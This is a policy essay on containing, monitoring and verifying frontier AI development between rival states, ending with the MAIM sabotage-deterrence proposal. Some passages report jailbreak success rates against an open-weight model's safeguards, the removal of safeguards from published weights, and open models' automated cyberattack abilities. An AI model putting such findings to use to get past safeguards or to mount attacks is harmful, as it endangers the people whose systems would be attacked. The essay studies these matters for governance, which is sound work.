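Know-how is harder to guard than model weights, because researchers publish, change jobs and talk to each other. Even the nuclear regime failed to contain it. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Dutch engineering firm where he worked, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Those buyers still had to build the centrifuges and hide them, whereas an AI developer who learns a better training method needs only the computers it already has. The developer may not even need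 a leak, since news that a method works can be enough for a rival to rediscover it, as DeepSeek's rapid answer to OpenAI's o1 suggests.

Developers can also learn from a rival's model through distillation. They send the model a very large number of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers, which doesn't require the original weights. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but customers still see the answers and can train their own models on them.

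### Who may use a model

A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model altogether. Publishing the weights permanently gives up most of this control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that anyone can then remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody is watching. Publishing them also lets users keep their data private, adapt the model and study how it works, so both choices have drawbacks.

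In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported strong skills of the same kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but a US government testing centre had also singled out GLM-5.3 among open-weight models for its cyber skills.

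In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use American models. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

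Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. That seems fair, since a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to regard a request as optional. Outsiders cannot easily tell what standard the officials apply. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

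This kind of control applies only to companies that Washington can pressure, and no American order binds Zhipu or Moonshot. Zhipu's earlier model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded in June that open-weight progress had made the argument about restricting access obsolete. That conclusion is too strong if restrictions give defenders a head start long enough to be useful.

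### How much time containment buys

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on a general index of AI ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well to the day the open model's weights became public.

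On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score of 337 matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then scored 368. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. At other releases, the lag has ranged from 71 days, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to 175 days, for Amazon's Ergo.

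The gap between open-weight and closed models appears to be about twice as long for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the index works. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which depends on how the difficulty of its questions is spread. The formula for a model's predicted score on a benchmark is:

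predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%, and its score should approach 100% as its capability rises. Epoch estimates each model's capability by picking the value that brings the predicted scores closest to the real ones, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch's general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so it added 34 to build the cyber version.

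Much of the difference between Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's arises because Epoch's covers cybersecurity. When Epoch measured general ability in May, it found an average gap of four months, close to Raschka's result. In cybersecurity, closed models had made an unusual leap. Epoch put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, so open developers had more to catch up on.

The two calculations also compared different models. Epoch published its cyber estimate before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were available. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, whereas Epoch's cyber data include Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Including restricted models can increase the leaders' measured lead.

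Both figures may be too low. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models long before they release anything, and open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

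AISI avoids some of these problems by running its own tests. In July it estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. The seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it warns against applying either figure to other subjects. Knowledge useful for biological weapons, for example, may spread at a different speed.

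In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had released the weights in November, about five months after the closed model came out. The lag between closed and open models had therefore stayed roughly the same, while the skills available to everyone had increased greatly. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

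In 2026, containing cyber skills gave defenders roughly half a year to prepare for attacks by people who depend on published weights. A state that steals a model or trains its own in secret may gain those skills much sooner.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can publish a model's weights and still try to withhold its most dangerous abilities by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. Users can undo a trained refusal more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. Moonshot tried this filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a comparison of the model with and without it.

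*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot responded after noticing that its models became better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

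It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

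The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57 percentage points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as programming. A model that can repair a large program has much of the skill needed to break into it. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the filter could not remove anything K3 had already learned.

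Outside tests confirm that the filtered model kept plenty of skill. It matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests and refused none of the tasks. In July, a British and American study had scored K3 at only 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Filtering seems more promising when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and developers remove it before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept material related to biological threats out of all the training text for some small models. The models remained poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who already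 had the right documents.

Moonshot says it does not want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed this principle, defenders would always have some warning, but a single developer can guarantee much less. Moonshot reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker hindered by Kimi's filtering could download that model instead.

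### Whether controls drive rivals apart

Restrictions aimed at a rival can speed up the race they are meant to slow. In 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the chip controls a failure and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. If he is right, the United States has given up sales and influence, and China will have less to lose by ignoring American concerns once it no longer needs American chips.

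Huang's company loses money from the controls, but his argument still deserves an answer. Defenders of the controls can reply that China set out to become self-sufficient well before 2022, notably in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015. The controls may have hastened that effort, but they did not start it. Pursuing self-sufficiency also does not guarantee good chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report an evident shortage of computing power at one of China's largest data centres. On this view, delaying China by a few years is worthwhile even if it eventually catches up.

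That addresses the point about self-sufficiency better than the point about distrust. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, the metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and suspended them only after Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce. Chinese officials have little reason to believe that chip controls are about safety when the US government describes AI as a race it intends to win and has loosened the controls in exchange for revenue.

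China's willingness to help enforce a control depends partly on whom the control is meant to stop. China has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but no such reason to help enforce a ban on itself. It could help track chips that go to criminal groups, or agree on what open-weight developers should test for before a release, without accepting permanent second place.

Stafford and Trager propose a way to get the rival to show restraint too, modelled on the nuclear bargain. In their mathematical model, the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries, and in exchange the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Regular payments would work less well. Once the leader was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer catch up, it could stop paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard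 could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, so both have a reason to keep their word even if neither can monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards for winning are high, however, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead sees no need to share anything, so strict export controls could prevent the bargain if they widen the gap too much.

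A leading state would also have to decide what to share. A country can run a power reactor on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors can check that it does. But Kimi's hacking skills improved with its general training, so a state that gave its rival a better coding model would probably also make that rival better at hacking. Safety methods and medical discoveries would be easier to share, though a state that is behind might not give up the race in return for them.

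## Watching what rivals build when they distrust each other

An agreement between rivals is unlikely to last if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it. Governments find out through monitoring, which means gathering information on what a rival is building, with or without its consent. Verification is monitoring to check whether a party is keeping an agreement.

### What is visible and what is not

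*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require extensive monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor any above 10^22. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. Inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips, bring them into known data centres and check what they compute. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s outside those centres. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

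Research is harder to observe than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Some ideas can be validated only at a large scale, which takes more chips and is easier to notice.

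Governments could also watch the researchers, since those able to advance the field plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. But AI companies are automating their research, and an AI system that does research can be copied and has no employment record. Nobody outside a data centre can count the copies working in it or see that one of them has found a better algorithm.

### Watching without the rival's help

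Satellites need no consent and are already in use. They find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which shrinks with the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared sites of different sizes:

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
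| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. This was a single test with public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it involved no deception. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Satellites also reveal little about how a data centre is used. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from satellite images and public records, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it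 or how much.

Spies can learn things that photographs can't show, such as what a laboratory plans to train next. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood agencies with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. However, governments can't control when someone will defect.

Sales records reveal chips that satellites miss. Few companies make advanced AI chips and their memory, so investigators can follow the chips from the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, but only 15% to a specific building. Perhaps a million have no identifiable owner.

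Governments with full access to customer records could find more chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips, enough to fill 30 sites of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Smugglers and front companies would hold some of them.

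Electricity records are another clue, if the local utility will share them. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run constantly, and a builder could mask its power use with one of theirs or generate its own power. Small clusters are also hard to spot, since millions of ordinary businesses each draw at least as much power as 100 H100s.

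### Asking people and going inside

Whistleblowers can reveal a secret project of any size if it employs people. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Governments could set this up quickly, but it would probably work less well in a police state. A project could also defeat it by using a small, isolated team and leaving most of the work to AI.

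Inspectors can count chips, seal rooms and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that states could start doing this immediately if they gave each other access. To learn what the chips are used for, inspectors could require the owner to account for every hour of their use, then repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. The site would pass if the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden training run. The owner could try to evade the check by splitting one run among many small sites.

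Inspections of declared sites will not find undeclared ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this with challenge inspections, which let a member demand a visit to any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one, which suggests that states find it hard to accuse each other of cheating even when the rules allow it.

Checks built into chips would make some visits unnecessary. Servers at known places can verify roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals, because the replies cannot travel faster than light. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key to prove that it is the right chip, but someone who extracted that key could fake the location. More ambitious designs would also record what the chip computes. Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods needed years of development,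 and in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described important parts as unfinished.

### Why states refuse inspectors

A state may refuse inspection even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough that a cheat would probably be caught, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

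In their mathematical model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side worse off militarily than having no deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. On this account, the obstacle to arms control is that inspectors also see things other than compliance, since distrust alone would not prevent a deal.

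Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that hid the weapons work. That office also ran his personal security, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt. They also had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections had not endangered Saddam, but this assumes that the American government wanted only disarmament.

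The theory better explains which weapons states agreed to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which inspectors would have had to verify. Britain opposed inspection partly because it did not want France to discover that British stocks of war material were dangerously low. During the Cold War, an attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded once missile silos could be counted by satellite.

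AI data centres are large and few, like battleships, but their use is easy to disguise, like military work in a civilian aircraft factory. One building may serve ordinary customers, run military software and train a secret model. An inspector who checks the training could learn the developer's methods or help steal the model. Knowledge of a site's layout and power supply would also help an attacker. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Iran's state media said Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

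Admitting a rival's inspectors to a laboratory adds little danger if the rival's spies can already get in. Anyone can find the largest data centres on a satellite image, and a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found security at leading laboratories "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". But a laboratory that tightens its security has more to lose by admitting inspectors, so better protection against theft could make verification harder to accept.

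### Revealing compliance and little else

Engineers are trying to build monitoring that reveals only whether a rival is complying. One method limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The group can still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little data, but it cannot join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge updates. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not see any code.

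*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at its link to the outside world. This avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust, which is hard to obtain when each suspects the other of planting a back door. Alternatively, an AI system could read all of a company's code and report only violations. Scher notes that inspectors would then have to make sure nobody had tricked the system or kept code from it.

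If states trusted none of these methods, they could still switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it (*The Closing Window*, 2026). This reveals almost nothing else, but the owner gives up all the income from the chips.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

Even perfectly safe monitoring can do harm if knowing a rival's capabilities leads a state to take more risks, as it usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that whether this knowledge increases risk-taking depends on how much luck is involved in the race.

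They keep the earlier model's choice between safety and speed, but the better performer no longer wins automatically. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

The number m measures decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead wins the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 50.

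If rivals learn that the gap between them is wide, the leader can be careful and the laggard has little reason to gamble. If they learn that it is narrow, both cut safety to get ahead. In a very decisive race, the harm from revealing narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from revealing wide ones. If the better performer always wins and enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 50%, but one that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 10%. Secrecy would have helped in the second case, because a capable state that cannot see its rival expects to win and takes more care. When luck matters more, cutting safety gains little, and openness makes the race safer than secrecy does. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes the safer option when m, which measures how decisive the race is, falls below about 6.

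Their historical examples are suggestive. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and started the space race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. Secrecy can also create false alarms. In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviets had only four, compared with forty American missiles. The United States still had more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance cannot have been the only cause of the buildup.

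For AI, the effect of openness depends on whether a small lead would be decisive. If self-improving AI lets a developer who is a few weeks ahead win everything, publishing each side's progress could be dangerous. If leads are temporary, as Arbel and Tokson argue, openness should calm the race. In both cases, a check that reports only whether a state is complying does not reveal to rivals how close the race is.

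### Catching a breakout in time

Detection is useful only if it comes before the cheat has won. Breakout time is how long a party needs to gain a decisive lead after it starts breaking an agreement. If monitors have the same chance, p, of noticing a violation each month, their chance of noticing it within t months is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If monitors have a 20% chance of detecting a breakout each month, they will catch a six-month breakout 74% of the time and a three-month breakout 49% of the time. They would need a 36% monthly chance to catch the three-month breakout 74% of the time. If the other side needs two months to respond, the chance of catching the breakout early enough falls to 59% for six months and 20% for three.

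The formula assumes that the chance of detection each month is independent of earlier months, which is probably too optimistic. A site that escaped notice in January because it was well hidden is likely to escape notice in February too. If there is a 30% chance that the concealment is perfect, the chance of detection cannot exceed 70%, however long the breakout takes.

AI progress shortens the time available to detect cheating, even while both sides obey an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it had relied heavily on learning from the leader's advances. But both sides keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts to cheat after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts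 after two years needs 5.7. With a 20% monthly chance of detection, the chance of catching the follower in time falls from 93% to 85% and then to 72%. If better algorithms allow the same work on fewer chips, the secret site can be smaller, and the monthly chance of detection falls too.

A moderate chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that holds, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1 if it is caught, because an open race follows. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which may be too often if cheating could lead to a catastrophe.

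As the window shrinks, the monitoring needed to maintain this deterrent costs more. In the example, after about 19 months it costs more than either side gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and if the cost doubles, the pause never begins. The payoffs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts, but both fall well short of the five years that Plan A's pause is supposed to last. Closer rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start.

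The threat to respond must also be believable. In Gan's scenario where an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than resume racing. Its threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, sees a similar weakness in practice. It argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the agreement, and keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped.

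### Two treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that enemies can accept intrusive inspection. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, which were so small and mobile that satellites could not verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets.

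As Coe and Vaynman describe, the negotiators then narrowed what inspectors would see. The United States proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. American officials knew that some violations might escape, but thought the risk of detection was high enough. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

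The treaty's later history supports the think tank's complaint about slow responses. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile but did not withdraw from the treaty until 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly in closed cities that most maps omitted. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, or more than 100 according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a violation but could not prove it, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist defected.

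Without verification, the Soviets also could not confirm that the United States had given up its own programme in 1969. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists put speed before safety partly because they feared the Americans would catch up. Inspectors might not have found everything, since a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, but they would have made the large Soviet programme harder to hide and might have eased the biologists' fear.

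Large clusters of AI chips resemble the INF missiles, because known factories make the chips and inspectors can count them. Small experiments and new algorithms are more like biological research. An agreement that limited only large training runs could therefore be verified fairly well, while a ban on AI research would depend heavily on informants.

The two leading AI powers have announced no way to verify their latest promise. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that people must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published that month by a team of Chinese and Western researchers, draws on the two countries' past cooperation to study what they could verify.

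### Detecting violations or preventing them

An agreement that only detects cheating may be unstable, because both sides keep chips they can turn to forbidden work at any moment. In Gan's model, such a pause can collapse even if nobody has cheated, simply because breaking it has become quicker. Each side may also fear that the other will cheat first.

Hardware could make some violations impossible, or at least slow them down. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a security processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant case. Depending on the agreement, the processor would either just report what the chip does or enforce a set of agreed rules, for example by refusing to take part in a training run above the limit. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat the processors or obtain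 other chips, so breakout would take longer. They argue that agreements based on this hardware could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

However, rivals would have to trust the processor's design. Each might suspect a hidden flaw, as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening encryption standards. One answer is to put two processors on every chip, one from each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

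Inspectors would also test finished devices. If they examine one in every thousand at random, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only about a 10% chance if there are 100. This should discourage anyone who needs thousands of chips for a secret training run. It protects much less against model theft, which may require only one compromised device.

Plan A goes further and would give each country the means to destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this could be a remote kill switch, or the countries could build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Neither side would then gain much by leaving the agreement. But a government that relied on those data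 centres for its economy or armed forces would be giving its rival a way to harm both. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement fully applies here, since the rival would be most tempted to use the switch in a crisis unrelated to AI.

The new hardware would not control the millions of ordinary chips already sold, whichever rules it enforced. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But owners would have to hand over their chips first, so inspectors would still have to search for the rest.

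## Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Unlike Plan A's threat to a rival's chips, it would not depend on a deal. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a name that recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without causing its own destruction.

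### How the threat works

The argument starts with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival could use the system to develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The first state believes its survival is at stake in both cases, so it threatens to disrupt the project while it still can. If the rival believes the threat, it does not try to build superintelligence.

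Disruption could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to start with mild measures and escalate only if the rival carries on. They present MAIM both as a prediction of what states will do anyway and as a policy worth strengthening. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that accepting one doesn't require accepting the other. Someone could, for example, expect great powers to sabotage each other and still think it reckless to encourage them.

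Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that the leading projects are easy targets at present. Data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Protecting them would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on winning.

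States have sabotaged weapons projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases are weaker evidence that threatening sabotage deters rivals, because the targets had gone ahead with their projects, and North Korea built its bomb even after the sabotage.

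The threat works only if the state making it can see how far the rival's project has come. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to supplement their spying with agreed verification. Both sides also need to know roughly what would provoke a response, which they could learn from talks about red lines. The threatened response must be believable, and a limited, proportionate one is easier to believe. Building data centres in remote places would help, since an attack there would kill fewer people.

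A state that holds back must also expect its rival to leave its ordinary AI work alone. The proposal therefore calls for ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves consumers. It also asks states not to protect their projects so heavily that a rival would think they were preparing a bid for dominance.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
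|---|---|---|
| **What a state threatens** | To destroy the attacker's society | To disrupt or destroy the rival's AI project |
| **When it acts** | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival finishes the project |
| **What triggers the response** | An attack that nobody could overlook | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| **What keeps the threat alive** | Weapons that survive a first strike | The ability to see and reach the rival's project |
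| **What happens if the rival moves first** | The victim can still retaliate | The rival may gain AI that can block any sabotage |
| **How long it has to last** | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can build a more verifiable system |

MAD and MAIM differ most in what happens after a first move. Under MAD, each side could suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gained by going first. But a state that waits too long under MAIM may be unable to respond. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on the futility of a first strike rather than a constant threat to launch one.

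Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They object to judging it by the standards of retaliation, and add that MAD has succeeded even though real conditions did not fully match its assumptions. This is a fair answer to critics who say only that the analogy is imperfect. But MAD was stable because retaliation was secure, so its long record is no evidence that MAIM would be stable too. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China have them.

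Those weapons limit what a saboteur can credibly threaten. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, examines attacks on AI projects in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks America's nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage large attacks on its AI industry, and that much the same is true of China's. Below some uncertain threshold, though, a state could mount subtle or limited attacks with little risk of a nuclear response. Threats of sabotage under MAIM are therefore most credible when the threatened attack would do little damage.

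Mazarr recalls that he, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman objected in an earlier essay that, without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about fragile supply chains partly answers this, since a saboteur may not have to hit everything to cause a long delay. But the sabotage would only cause a delay, and the saboteur would have to keep threatening a state that was willing to rebuild.

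### Do states fear superintelligence enough?

A government will not risk war over a rival's AI project unless it expects something terrible from the project's success. In another chapter of the same volume, James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Nuclear powers can hide their weapons in submarines, move them on trucks, use decoys and keep their control systems off outside networks. An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike against all these defences at once, so even a superintelligence could not give it much confidence of success. If conquest remains impossible, Fearon argues, there is less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from building superintelligence first.

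Mueller stresses, however, that leaders will act on what they believe, and therefore advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of advanced AI to an insecure rival. The newsletter Import AI drew a similar lesson from a RAND study of preventive attacks, concluding that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". But Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want China to worry more about that race. The belief that would move China to threaten sabotage would also give it a stronger reason to build superintelligence itself.

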